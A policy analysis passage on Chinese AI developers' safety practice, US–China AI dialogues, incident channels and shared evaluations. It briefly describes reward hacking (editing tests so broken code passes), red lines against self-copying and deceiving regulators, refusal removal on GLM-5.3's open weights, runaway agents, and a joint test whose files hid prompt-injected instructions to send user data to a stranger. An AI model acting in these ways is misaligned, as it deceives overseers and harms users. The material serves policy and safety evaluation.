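CAICT is the body best placed to turn the guidance into tests. In July 2025 it published security ratings for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. According to ChinAI, it rated nine as medium risk and two as high risk. In February 2026 it widened its benchmark to cover deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous domains, but the tests it announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of that list. It has also usually published results without naming the models, so a company with a poor score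 doesn't lose customers or face questions about it.

CnAISDA, whose hub is Tsinghua University in Beijing, is not set up to do significant testing of its own. Its leaders include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner. Its founding document calls for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". So far it has mostly represented China abroad. AI Frontiers contrasts this role with the "AI safety supervision system" that the Communist Party called for in 2024, which many observers had expected to test models at home.

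Shanghai AI Laboratory has done more technical work. In July 2025 it published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI, along with test results for Chinese and foreign models. The framework starts from unacceptable outcomes, or "red lines", such as a model helping someone to build a biological weapon. A "yellow line" is a concrete threat scenario that could contribute to such an outcome, defined by where the model would be deployed, who or what the threat would come from, and which ability would make the harm possible. A model in the green zone can go into ordinary use with monitoring. One in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and one in the red zone should not go ahead.

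American and British developers and institutes use much the same logic, and the laboratory ran its tests on Inspect, software made by the UK AI Security Institute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, took the results as a sign that Chinese and Western evaluators were converging on the same risks and methods. However, Lingua Sinica's *China Chatbot 26* reports that a substantial part of the regulator's own safety tests checks whether a model follows the Party's definition of safety.

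### What companies did in 2026

On 14 August Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). A Concordia AI researcher said that, to their knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified delaying an open release on safety grounds before (ChinaTechNews, *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*, 2026). Z.ai also screens risky requests, monitors the model's work and has trained it to refuse malicious tasks.

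Once someone downloads GLM-5.3's weights, the model's trained refusals are the only safeguard left. According to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026), Anthropic got past those refusals with fairly simple techniques. It also made an altered copy that refused less and could still do most ordinary tasks. GLM-5.3 built complete exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Anthropic's own Mythos Preview. Anthropic has an interest in these results because it competes with Z.ai and keeps its own weights private, but British testers had found DeepSeek's refusals just as easy to get round. Z.ai's delay in publishing the weights probably reduced risk very little. It matters mainly as a precedent, because Z.ai has publicly accepted that hacking ability is a reason not to publish a model straight away.

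When Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October, it said it had removed cyber-related data from the model's training corpus and reinforcement learning environments, The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reported. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal hacking benchmark, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. Nobody outside the company has checked those figures. Users can't get around this safeguard as easily as a refusal, because the model never learned some of the skills, but someone with enough data and computing power could teach them to it.

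The reduction is small, and K3.1 Pro still did better than the previous Kimi model. Moonshot also said it aims not to release open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If "absolute frontier" means the best model anywhere, the aim does not restrict Moonshot while its models trail the American ones. If it means the best model that anyone can download, the aim could force Moonshot to hold back a competitive product. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 4 November, and outside testers will then be able to check at least the first claim.

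ByteDance's new safety department is weaker evidence of change than its name suggests. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) describes a top-level unit under Wang Yinglei, a former TikTok executive who oversaw platform responsibility and livestreaming. The unit reportedly grew out of a data team set up in 2023. Its reported tasks are finding, generating, cleaning and grading training data, and don't include dangerous-capability tests. A unit at that level could eventually get the authority to delay a model.

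Concordia AI reported in October that DeepSeek has worked on reducing reward hacking in agents. A model reward-hacks when it earns a high score by exploiting a fault in the scoring, for example by editing a test so that a broken program passes. Safety researchers worry about this because a model that learns to cheat its graders may also learn to hide what it is doing. Customers also don't want to pay for a coding agent that fakes its results, so DeepSeek had a commercial reason to do this work even if no one there takes catastrophic risk seriously.

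### Concordia AI's risk monitor

Concordia AI has tried to measure whether the models themselves are becoming safer. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tests models from 15 leading developers around the world, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, for cyber offence, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, a summary of the platform's first results, describes it as the first such platform in China to focus on catastrophic risks.

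The platform tests models for dangerous abilities and for safety, such as whether they refuse harmful requests. Concordia AI combines the two kinds of results into a Risk Index for each domain, so the index rises as a model becomes more capable and falls as its safeguards improve.

A simplified index with invented numbers shows how the index can rise from one model to the next even when safeguards improve. Suppose the index is the model's ability score multiplied by the share of harmful requests it accepts. A model with an ability score of 40 that accepts 20% of harmful requests gets 8. If its successor has an ability score of 80 and accepts only 15%, it gets 12, which is 50% higher.

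The early results, for models released up to 2025, showed sharp rises in all four domains over the preceding year. Concordia AI reported that in the first quarter of 2026 safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety had stagnated. It launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July and announced in August that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

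The August jump is hard to interpret. Models became much better at hacking during the spring and summer, but Concordia AI introduced the new version at the same time, so changes to the tests may explain some of the rise. The platform also covers American models, so a higher index doesn't reflect Chinese developers alone. For open models, the index may even understate the risk, because a good refusal score means little once users can remove the refusals.

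The first-quarter pattern is more useful here. Chinese regulators already check whether models refuse forbidden requests, and business customers want this too, so companies have reason to improve refusals. Until recently, neither group asked whether models deceive their testers or resist correction. Safeguards have improved where authorities or customers ask for them. But the same data include Western models, and Western companies also find refusals easier to train than honesty, so the split between refusals and honesty may simply reflect which problem is harder.

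### Safety as compliance

Developers gave visitors to the July 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai an account that fits this pattern. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) collects the visitors' impressions for the Asia Society, an American non-profit. Alvin Wang Graylin found that frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of complying with government rules, which they already find burdensome, and not as a research priority of their own. He found that they paid little attention to chemical and biological misuse, and that loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. Several people told him that American chip restrictions leave the laboratories with less computing power for safety tests.

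Paul Triolo attended the same conference and came away more hopeful. He saw Shanghai AI Laboratory, Tsinghua, the standards bodies and the big developers together in technical workshops. He describes them as a growing network in which Shanghai builds the testing tools while groups in Beijing work out which risks to test for. He says the main weakness is Shanghai AI Laboratory's role, since there is little public evidence that it can legally demand access to a rival's model before release, and it would be judging its competitors because it develops models itself.

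The two accounts are compatible, because Graylin mostly describes companies and Triolo mostly describes the institutions around them. China has more people who know how to test for catastrophic risks than it had in 2024, but they can't make DeepSeek or Moonshot do anything. The announcements by Z.ai and Moonshot came after these conversations and go beyond what the law then required. Both announcements concern hacking, where officials in Beijing and Washington were already pressing the companies. DeepSeek's work on reward hacking comes closest to a comparable step on loss of control.

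### Which causes the evidence can separate

Domestic regulation has the clearest record. Alibaba and ByteDance withdrew their agent features because of a rule, and there is no serious rival explanation.

Regulation may also explain the restraint on hacking, but the only evidence is timing. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that takes a hard line on Beijing, wrote on 9 July that China's Commerce Ministry had reportedly met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss export controls on both closed and open models. Z.ai announced its delay five weeks later. In October two ministries proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, which would ban exports of malicious-code generation and restrict vulnerability discovery, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Moonshot announced its cuts the following week, but it had to remove the data before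 training the model, so it almost certainly decided before the October draft appeared. It could have been responding to the earlier discussions.

Moonshot could equally have been protecting its sales. Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese laboratories earn little from text models at home and that a growing share of their revenue comes from abroad. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* recounts that after Kimi K3 came out, American officials accused Moonshot of training it on the output of an Anthropic model, which Moonshot denies, and floated measures to restrict access to Chinese models. A company that depends on foreign customers has good reason to look careful at such a moment. Commercial pressure also limits how careful it can be, because customers choose these models for their coding ability, which overlaps with hacking ability.

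There is strong evidence of imitation in documents. The December 2024 commitments closely follow the Seoul text, and Shanghai AI Laboratory used British software and Western-style thresholds. Imitation has changed companies' conduct much less. They adopted the language of the Seoul commitments but did not publish thresholds.

Western practice is also getting weaker in places. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a set of grades from an American non-profit, recommends that Anthropic reverse the weakening of its commitment to pause. It adds that the leading Western companies' frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds and genuinely independent audits. Chinese developers that follow their Western rivals could therefore weaken their own safety practice too.

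Direct foreign engagement is the hardest cause to detect. The best-documented attempt was at Seoul, where foreign governments asked for a commitment and Zhipu gave one but didn't publish the thresholds. Zhipu was later the first company in China to delay releasing open weights for stated safety reasons, and its earlier contacts might have contributed to that. But Moonshot, which never signed at Seoul, made deeper changes. Engagement has had more visible success with experts and officials. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report on global AI governance that Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. The report warned of loss of control and threats to human survival, and it came out through a conference that China's AI regulator organises. Track-two meetings may have introduced some of these ideas to the people who write the frameworks,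 but published papers could also have done so.

| Change | Cause with the best support | Other causes the evidence can't exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Industry commitments, December 2024 | Imitation of the Seoul text | Foreign engagement, encouragement from the state |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory framework, July 2025 | Imitation of Western methods | Foreign engagement through shared contacts |
| Withdrawal of agent features, summer 2026 | Domestic regulation | None that is plausible |
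| Two-week delay of GLM-5.3 weights, August 2026 | None stands out | Expected regulation, reputation abroad, imitation |
| ByteDance data and safety department, August 2026 | Commercial need for better data | Regulation |
| DeepSeek work on reward hacking, reported October 2026 | Commercial need for reliable agents | Concern about loss of control |
| Less cyber data in Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | None stands out | Expected regulation, American threats, test results from abroad |

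Some kinds of evidence could show whether a change came from engagement or imitation. A Chinese developer might adopt a method that foreigners had shared only in private. Companies that attended a series of meetings might change before similar companies that did not attend, or someone present when a company made its decision might describe the discussion. None of the changes in the table comes with such evidence, so anyone who credits a particular dialogue with one of them is mostly guessing.

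The figures in this paragraph are illustrative judgements. Over the next five years, Chinese developers might close 20% to 50% of the gap between their present practice and the best practice anywhere. Progress might be near 20% if Beijing keeps to guidance and the companies continue to make small voluntary gestures, and near 50% if the agent standard and the export controls take effect and regulators then require tests for dangerous capabilities before release. Direct foreign engagement might account for a tenth to a quarter of that progress, or 2% to 12% of the gap.

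Most of that effect would probably come through Chinese standards committees and state testers, because companies do what regulators require and have mostly ignored their own promises. A funder who can reach the people drafting the agent standard has a better chance than one who can reach a safety team at Moonshot. Imitation would add something to the 2% to 12%, and it requires no access to China. Shanghai AI Laboratory could use Inspect because the British government had funded and published it. Funding public test methods for Western developers therefore also improves safety practice in China somewhat.

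## What unofficial dialogues can deliver

Most direct foreign engagement with Chinese AI experts has been through unofficial, or "track-two", dialogues. Nobody at these meetings can order DeepSeek or Moonshot to do anything. A dialogue reduces risk only if it changes what a regulator or a company later decides, and several steps in between have to succeed for that to happen.

### How a meeting could reduce risk

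The organisers, usually one institution in each country, choose whom to invite. They want experts whom decision-makers at home listen to, such as former officials, senior scientists and sometimes company staff. Serving officials stay away or come only as private individuals, so that no remark counts as a negotiating position.

The participants compare what each side means by words like "control", what worries its government and which limits it might accept. Some groups also write a shared text. Typically the organisers circulate a draft, the participants bargain over the wording in both languages, and those who accept the result sign as individuals, without binding their employers. Much of the value is in the bargaining, because each side learns which sentences the other can't accept.

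Afterwards the participants take the ideas home and brief officials, advise companies or join committees that write standards. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), the former US official R. David Edelman explains that governments might listen because officials rely on outsiders to work out options, as they don't have time to hold 100-hour dialogues or write 50-page studies themselves. He adds that officials keep full deniability, since they can adopt an idea or walk away from it. That deniability makes results hard to trace, because a government that adopts an idea has no reason to credit the meeting.

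A meeting changes a decision only if several steps all succeed, so their chances multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a meeting has a 50% chance of producing a usable proposal, the proposal has a 30% chance of reaching someone with authority, and that person has a 10% chance of acting on it. Then about one meeting in 67 changes a decision. Better guest lists make a proposal more likely to reach someone with authority, and good timing makes that person more likely to act on it.

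### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Participants include Ryan Hass, a former US official, and Edelman on the American side, and Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, on the Chinese side. Most of the dialogue concerns how AI could cause a war that neither government wanted. Edelman says both countries also worry about terrorists and criminals using AI for hacking or biological weapons. Of these topics, this misuse is the closest to developers' safety practice.

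One public output is an interim report from the Tsinghua centre, which *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) cites. The paper also cites two proposals for an official US–China dialogue on AI that Hass had co-written by then. So advice from a track-two participant was available before the governments met in Geneva in May 2024, but the meeting still went badly.

Hass says that some meetings in the dialogue seem to achieve nothing, and then sudden gains follow. That is plausible, and it means a funder shouldn't judge a series by one meeting. But this pattern also makes the claim of progress hard to disprove, unless the organisers say beforehand what would count as a gain. Hass and Edelman are describing their own project, so their account needs outside support.

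### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together scientists and publish what they agree on. Participants at the first meeting, at Ditchley Park near Oxford in October 2023, called for coordinated global action on AI risks. At the second, in Beijing in March 2024, they named red lines that no AI system should cross, including copying itself without human approval and deceiving regulators. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim et al., 2025) counts these two statements among the main achievements of unofficial diplomacy on AI, though Siddiqui works for Safe AI Forum, which runs the series. The series issued further statements in Venice in September 2024 and Shanghai in July 2025.

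Some of this language later appeared in Chinese documents. Shanghai AI Laboratory built its 2025 risk framework around red lines, and the 2026 version of the national governance framework covers models that deceive their evaluators. The dialogues may have contributed to this, but Western developers published similar thresholds over the same period, and Chinese officials have long used "red line" for other limits, such as the minimum area of farmland.

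The dialogues have a worse record of changing conduct. Guest and Williams note that some people from companies signed the Beijing statement. More than two years later, no major Chinese developer had published full dangerous-capability results for a frontier text model. The statements probably influenced the vocabulary of researchers and officials more than they influenced any company's releases.

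### Geneva and the nuclear statement

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to official talks on AI when they met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about creating an emergency channel. A large American delegation went to the talks in Geneva the following May with high hopes. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls.

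Participants and observers explain the failure differently. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, says that Chinese officials see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap, and that they found extreme risks abstract because their companies concentrated on applying AI. Hass calls the meeting "shambolic" and blames poor preparation, which left the two sides expecting different agendas. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* adds that generalist diplomats and security staff ran the channel, and that neither side had institutions with both technical capacity and authority over frontier models. Unofficial talks can help with preparation and expertise, but they can do much less about the suspicion Sullivan describes.

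In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The *Los Angeles Times* describes this as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, which is a much broader promise. Under the narrower wording, a warning system could use AI to judge whether missiles were coming, provided a human still decided whether to fire. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua thinks a total ban on AI in those systems is unrealistic and wants the two countries to agree on red lines for its use, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* in Concordia AI's newsletter.

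The Geneva channel then lapsed. Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue it and that they didn't seem particularly interested.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

After Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors and might begin within four to eight weeks. They began about eighteen weeks after the visit, on 20 September, when Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York for trade talks. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI in a single sentence at the end.

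That meeting still covered more than the one in Geneva. According to 星島日報's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026), Bessent said the two sides had agreed on a formal channel with an emergency hotline and wanted a common view of major risks such as runaway agents. Two years earlier, Chinese officials had dismissed the same subject as theoretical.

Trump and Xi endorsed the channel in Washington a few days later. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the leaders also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include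 an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips. Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump said at least minimal safety measures would be good. When reporters asked what those would be, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

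Bessent made the most specific claim about Shenzhen the next day. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). An automatic system that shoots down an incoming missile would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. VOA found no mention of the agreement in any written statement from the talks (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or who would monitor it.

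The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two governments had scheduled the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November. The report was published before that date, so it is not evidence that the round took place.

| Meeting | What the two sides agreed | What they have not settled in public |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Nothing concrete | A common agenda |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Limits on AI in warning and command systems, and any way to check |
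| Beijing, May 2026 | To start a government dialogue on AI | Scope and participants |
| Washington, September 2026 | To continue the dialogue and set up an incident channel | What an incident is, when to report one, and who answers |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions, by Bessent's account | A written text, the meaning of "major", and monitoring |

### The missing parts of the incident channel

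Suppose an American company's AI agent accidentally breaks into a Chinese hospital's network. The company has to notice and tell Washington. An official there has to decide whether the case is serious enough to report, and then call a Chinese official who has the authority to act and enough technical knowledge to judge the explanation. The Chinese official then has to believe it was an accident.

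Paul Triolo, the technology policy analyst who attended the 2026 Shanghai conference, told VOA that each government would first need domestic rules requiring large AI developers to disclose serious incidents. The two sides would then have to agree on how severe an incident must be before one alerts the other, and probably assign technical staff to handle this. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects them to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao suggests starting with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asks whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as an incident.

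The incident channel could do more for safety at Chinese developers than anything else the two governments have agreed, including the promise about nuclear weapons, which changes nothing at a company like Moonshot. A company that must report runaway agents has to monitor them, keep records and decide who is responsible for reporting. Alibaba and ByteDance withdrew product features quickly when a binding rule required it, so a Chinese reporting duty would probably change what companies do faster than another voluntary commitment.

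### Whether unofficial talks caused any of this

A simple rival explanation for the agreements of 2026 is that Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments with its ability to find and exploit software flaws. Officials told the *Los Angeles Times* that this alarm prompted the discussions about reviving an emergency channel. Sullivan said the administration's attitude had changed "in the past few weeks". In the same month the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a prominent Beijing think tank, cited Mythos as an example of how fast AI risks were growing.

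The timing supports this explanation. Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for a return to official talks in January 2026, and the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic risks in February. Both spoke before Anthropic unveiled Mythos, but official talks began only after the alarm that followed.

Unofficial talks have a better claim to having shaped some of the content. Just before the May summit, Xiao proposed technical exchanges on safety evaluation and a channel for the two governments to communicate about AI incidents. By November the governments had agreed on an incident channel, and Bessent expected an exchange of testing practices. But officials had discussed an emergency channel as early as 2023, so Xiao's group can't claim the idea as its own. The break-in at Hugging Face in July also gave both governments an obvious reason to want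 such a channel.

The nuclear statement is even harder to attribute. It falls within the Brookings–Tsinghua group's subject, and the group had been meeting for five years by then, but Concordia AI credits the official Geneva meeting with producing the agreement.

A fair guess is that alarm over Mythos determined when the governments talked, while years of expert contact had some influence on what they talked about. To use invented numbers, if the chance of official talks in 2026 was 90% without any unofficial dialogue and 93% with it, the dialogues raised the chance by 3 percentage points. They might have contributed more by making the talks better informed, but nobody has published evidence that would settle this, such as a record of an official using a proposal from one of the meetings.

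### The Pugwash precedent

Supporters of unofficial dialogue often point to the Pugwash conferences of the Cold War. Twenty-two scientists from both blocs and elsewhere met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in 1957 to discuss nuclear weapons, and the meetings continued through several crises. The organisation and one of its founders, the physicist Joseph Rotblat, shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

Historians can trace some ideas from these meetings to governments. At a conference in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic seismic stations to detect underground nuclear tests with fewer foreign inspectors. About three months later, in December, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered President Kennedy a few such stations on Soviet soil. But the two sides still couldn't agree on inspections, and their 1963 treaty did not ban underground tests.

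The claim for unofficial dialogues on missile defence is more ambitious. In 1967 the Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin rejected the American argument that defences against missiles would speed up the arms race, and five years later Moscow signed a treaty limiting them. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argued in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that Soviet scientists who had heard the argument from Americans at Pugwash and similar meetings helped to change their government's mind. But Moscow had other reasons to want limits, since missile defences were expensive and unreliable and the United States had approved its own system in 1969. Historians can show that the argument reached Soviet officials and who carried it, but not that Moscow would have refused the treaty without those conversations.

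Two differences matter for AI. First, historians had to wait decades for Soviet archives and memoirs. A funder deciding on a grant can't wait that long, so it could ask participants to keep a confidential record of whom they briefed and what those people did next. Second, the superpowers owned their nuclear weapons, so persuading the government was enough, but private companies build frontier AI, as Edelman points out. The comparison fits China better than the United States because Beijing can overrule its companies.

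### How dialogues fail

A dialogue can gather distinguished people who have no influence over any developer. If no participant can delay a model's release, write a rule or get a meeting with someone who can, the discussion probably won't change what developers do. Another sign of a lack of influence is that companies endorse the group's statement and then release models as before, as happened after the Beijing red lines.

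Participants and governments can also use talks for publicity. The sign is a series of statements that set no dates, name no one responsible and don't follow up on the previous promise. Guest and Williams note a related complaint from American policymakers that Washington has to make concessions just to get talks. The *Los Angeles Times* describes a version in which Beijing stresses how far behind it is and gets easier terms. Unofficial meetings are less prone to this problem because their participants have nothing to concede, but they can still make a government look more cooperative than it is.

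Governments sometimes suspend talks when they are most needed. The United States and China agreed in 1998 to hold talks to reduce the risk of accidents at sea and in the air. According to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*, the meetings stopped in August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and resumed in April 2024. The twenty-month gap came during a period of high tension. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has lasted through periods of heightened tension, which is an advantage of the unofficial form.

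Unofficial contact can weaken more quietly, though. Xiao writes that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet. She wants them to be able to meet online or in third countries, without worrying that attending will make later travel harder. Early signs of weakening would be refused visas, company staff who stop coming, and meetings that cover only harmless subjects.

A less visible failure is for both sides to agree on a sentence but mean different things by it. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so "AI safety" can mean stopping a model from escaping, protecting a network or controlling what people read. At Geneva the mismatch became clear during the meeting. It is worse when it stays hidden, as may have happened at Shenzhen, where the presidents endorsed safety measures without discussing what they were. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University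 says China won't accept frameworks that the US alone defines. Participants can test for a hidden mismatch with little effort by asking each side to apply the agreed sentence to the same three or four cases and comparing the answers.

### The proposed agendas

Guest and Williams wrote their agenda for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, in the same month as the Geneva meeting. They looked for useful topics that wouldn't spread dangerous know-how or reveal a country's capabilities. Their list includes red lines, how AI accidents could happen, and lessons from implementing safety practices such as risk assessments before release and outside audits. Among technical topics, they favour methods that add little to a model's abilities, such as detecting unusual behaviour or discouraging a system from seeking power. They leave out the risk that foreign agents target attendees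 and don't weigh the benefits against possible leaks.

The Oxford agenda starts from 44 government and company documents, which Siddiqui and his co-authors read in the original languages. They marked every passage about a risk or a way of governing AI, rated how far China and the United States agreed, and found at least moderate agreement on every major category of risk except privacy. The evidence is limited because the sample had about twice as many Chinese documents as American ones, the researchers used no formal measure of how consistently they had classified passages, and they finished before Trump withdrew Biden's executive order on AI. Agreement on paper is also a weak guide to conduct, as the broken promises from Seoul show.

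The policy version, *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025), groups its recommended topics by who should discuss them. Governments would discuss tests for dangerous capabilities and how to keep models from non-state actors. Governments and companies would explore technical standards for reliability, and industry groups would bring in Chinese companies, particularly on labelling AI-generated content. Unofficial dialogues would cover newer approaches to safety, on which governments have no fixed position yet. Bessent's stated aims in 2026 are close to the topics proposed for governments, although there is no evidence that he took them from the Oxford work.

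The Asia Society, whose analysis predates the September talks, thinks the main practical obstacle is bureaucratic. It describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries between the people who can test a model and the people who can make binding decisions. The US testing body, CAISI, relies on voluntary agreements with companies. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new director after four days because he had worked at Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told it to temporarily stop publishing evaluations. In China, at least eight ministries, agencies and military bodies have a stake, and none has clear authority to evaluate frontier risks.

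The Asia Society expects one to two years of work to produce a loose set of technical channels and small confidence-building measures, starting with hacking and biological misuse. It sees nuclear, biological and radiological risks as perhaps the easiest early subject for technical exchange, because neither government wants those abilities to spread. The September talks then put a treasury secretary and a vice-premier, both trade negotiators, in charge. Unlike the Geneva delegations, they have direct access to their presidents, but neither leads an agency that tests models.

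### Whether official talks make unofficial ones more valuable

Official talks have made general unofficial meetings less useful. When governments weren't speaking, participants could use these meetings to maintain contacts and argue for restarting talks. Another broad statement in favour of cooperation now adds little. Chinese participants may also become more cautious if they fear that officials will treat their remarks as hints about Beijing's position.

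Detailed work has become more valuable because the governments have agreed to things they haven't defined. For example, a workshop might draft a definition of an AI incident and a reporting threshold. Without official talks, the draft might have a 1% chance of adoption within two years (these numbers are invented). With talks under way and these details still unsettled, the chance might be 10%. Officials might have written something just as good in half of the cases where the draft was adopted, so the workshop would deserve credit for 5 percentage points, still five times as much as without talks.

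The workshop's value depends on who attends. It would need people who know how developers detect a runaway agent, someone who can reach Bessent's small staff, and Chinese participants close to the officials drafting the national standard on agents. Few people combine the technical knowledge, the languages and the access, and that is a bigger constraint than money. A grant that frees one of them for a year would probably achieve more than another general conference. The workshop would also be useful if the official talks collapsed, because the draft and the working relationships would be ready when the talks resumed.

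## Shared evaluations and technical exchange, and what they can leak

The exchange of testing practices that Bessent expects from the official talks could be fairly harmless, because experts can describe their testing in general terms without revealing much. But if they run tests together or share safety tools, they have to hand over code, results or access to a model, and some of that could help the other side build more dangerous systems. How much leaks depends on how they set up the work and what they test for.

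### Three designs for a shared evaluation

In a joint test, two teams evaluate the same model and check each other's work. This is the best way to catch mistakes, but both teams learn the test questions, the model's answers and the techniques that draw out its best performance. If American and Chinese teams tested models' hacking ability this way, each would learn the other's best attacks.

In parallel tests, the parties agree on a written procedure, apply it to models at home and compare the results. Neither side hands over a model, but each has to trust that the other followed the procedure and reported its scores honestly. Both sides can easily check the procedure by running it on the same open-weight model. If their scores match, they are probably measuring the same thing, though either could still lie about its unreleased models.

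A government can also test the other country's publicly available models without the developer's permission. If the weights are public, the testers can run the model on their own servers, and the developer never sees the questions. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer receives the questions. This design is the easiest to start, but it is also the least likely to change what the developer does, because the developer has promised nothing.

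| Design | Access | Security | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint test | Both teams use the same model and share code and outputs | A sealed test environment, and rules on who keeps the outputs | Export rules can cover code and results in sensitive fields |
| Parallel tests | Each team needs access to models at home | Protection for any secret test questions | Each side needs permission to send results abroad |
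| Testing the other side's public models | Downloaded weights, or an account with the developer | A secure server for downloaded models | The model's licence or terms of use |

### What allied institutes learned from testing together

Governments that trust each other have tried joint testing. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. They chose easy public tests, including school maths questions and a reading test with some unanswerable questions, because they wanted to learn how to test together.

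Singapore's institute scored the model at 89.9% on the maths questions and the American one at 96.4%, although both had shown it the same eight worked examples. The teams then shared their code and the model's outputs and found that the gap came from differences in how their software picked out the final answer and how much text it let the model write. After the fix, Singapore's score was 96.2%.

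The two teams' scores differed more on the reading test, and this time nobody had made a mistake. The American team scored the model at 82.7 out of 100 and the British team at 73.3. The American score was higher because that team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent extra time improving the instructions.

Parallel tests with China could produce similar discrepancies. If the American and Chinese governments agreed to report any model that scored above 80 on a test of some dangerous skill, a nine-point difference could put the same model above the threshold in one country and below it in the other. The institutes found the errors in the maths test by reading each other's outputs, but in a hacking test those outputs could contain working attacks, which neither government would want to hand over. American and Chinese testers would do better to start with subjects where the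 outputs are harmless, and to agree in advance on how hard each team will try to get a high score.

The network has run two more exercises. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second, which tested whether models follow safety rules in different languages (Australia's Department of Industry, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The third tested AI agents. The UK led the part on hacking, and Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of private information.

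*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Singapore's part, which used 158 tasks, half on fraud and half on leaks, in English and eight other languages. In a typical task, an agent had to read a file in which the testers had hidden an instruction to send the user's data to a stranger. The agents worked with fake tools, so they couldn't do real damage. Two other AI models judged whether each agent had behaved safely, and human reviewers judged the same cases so the institutes could measure how often the AI judges were wrong.

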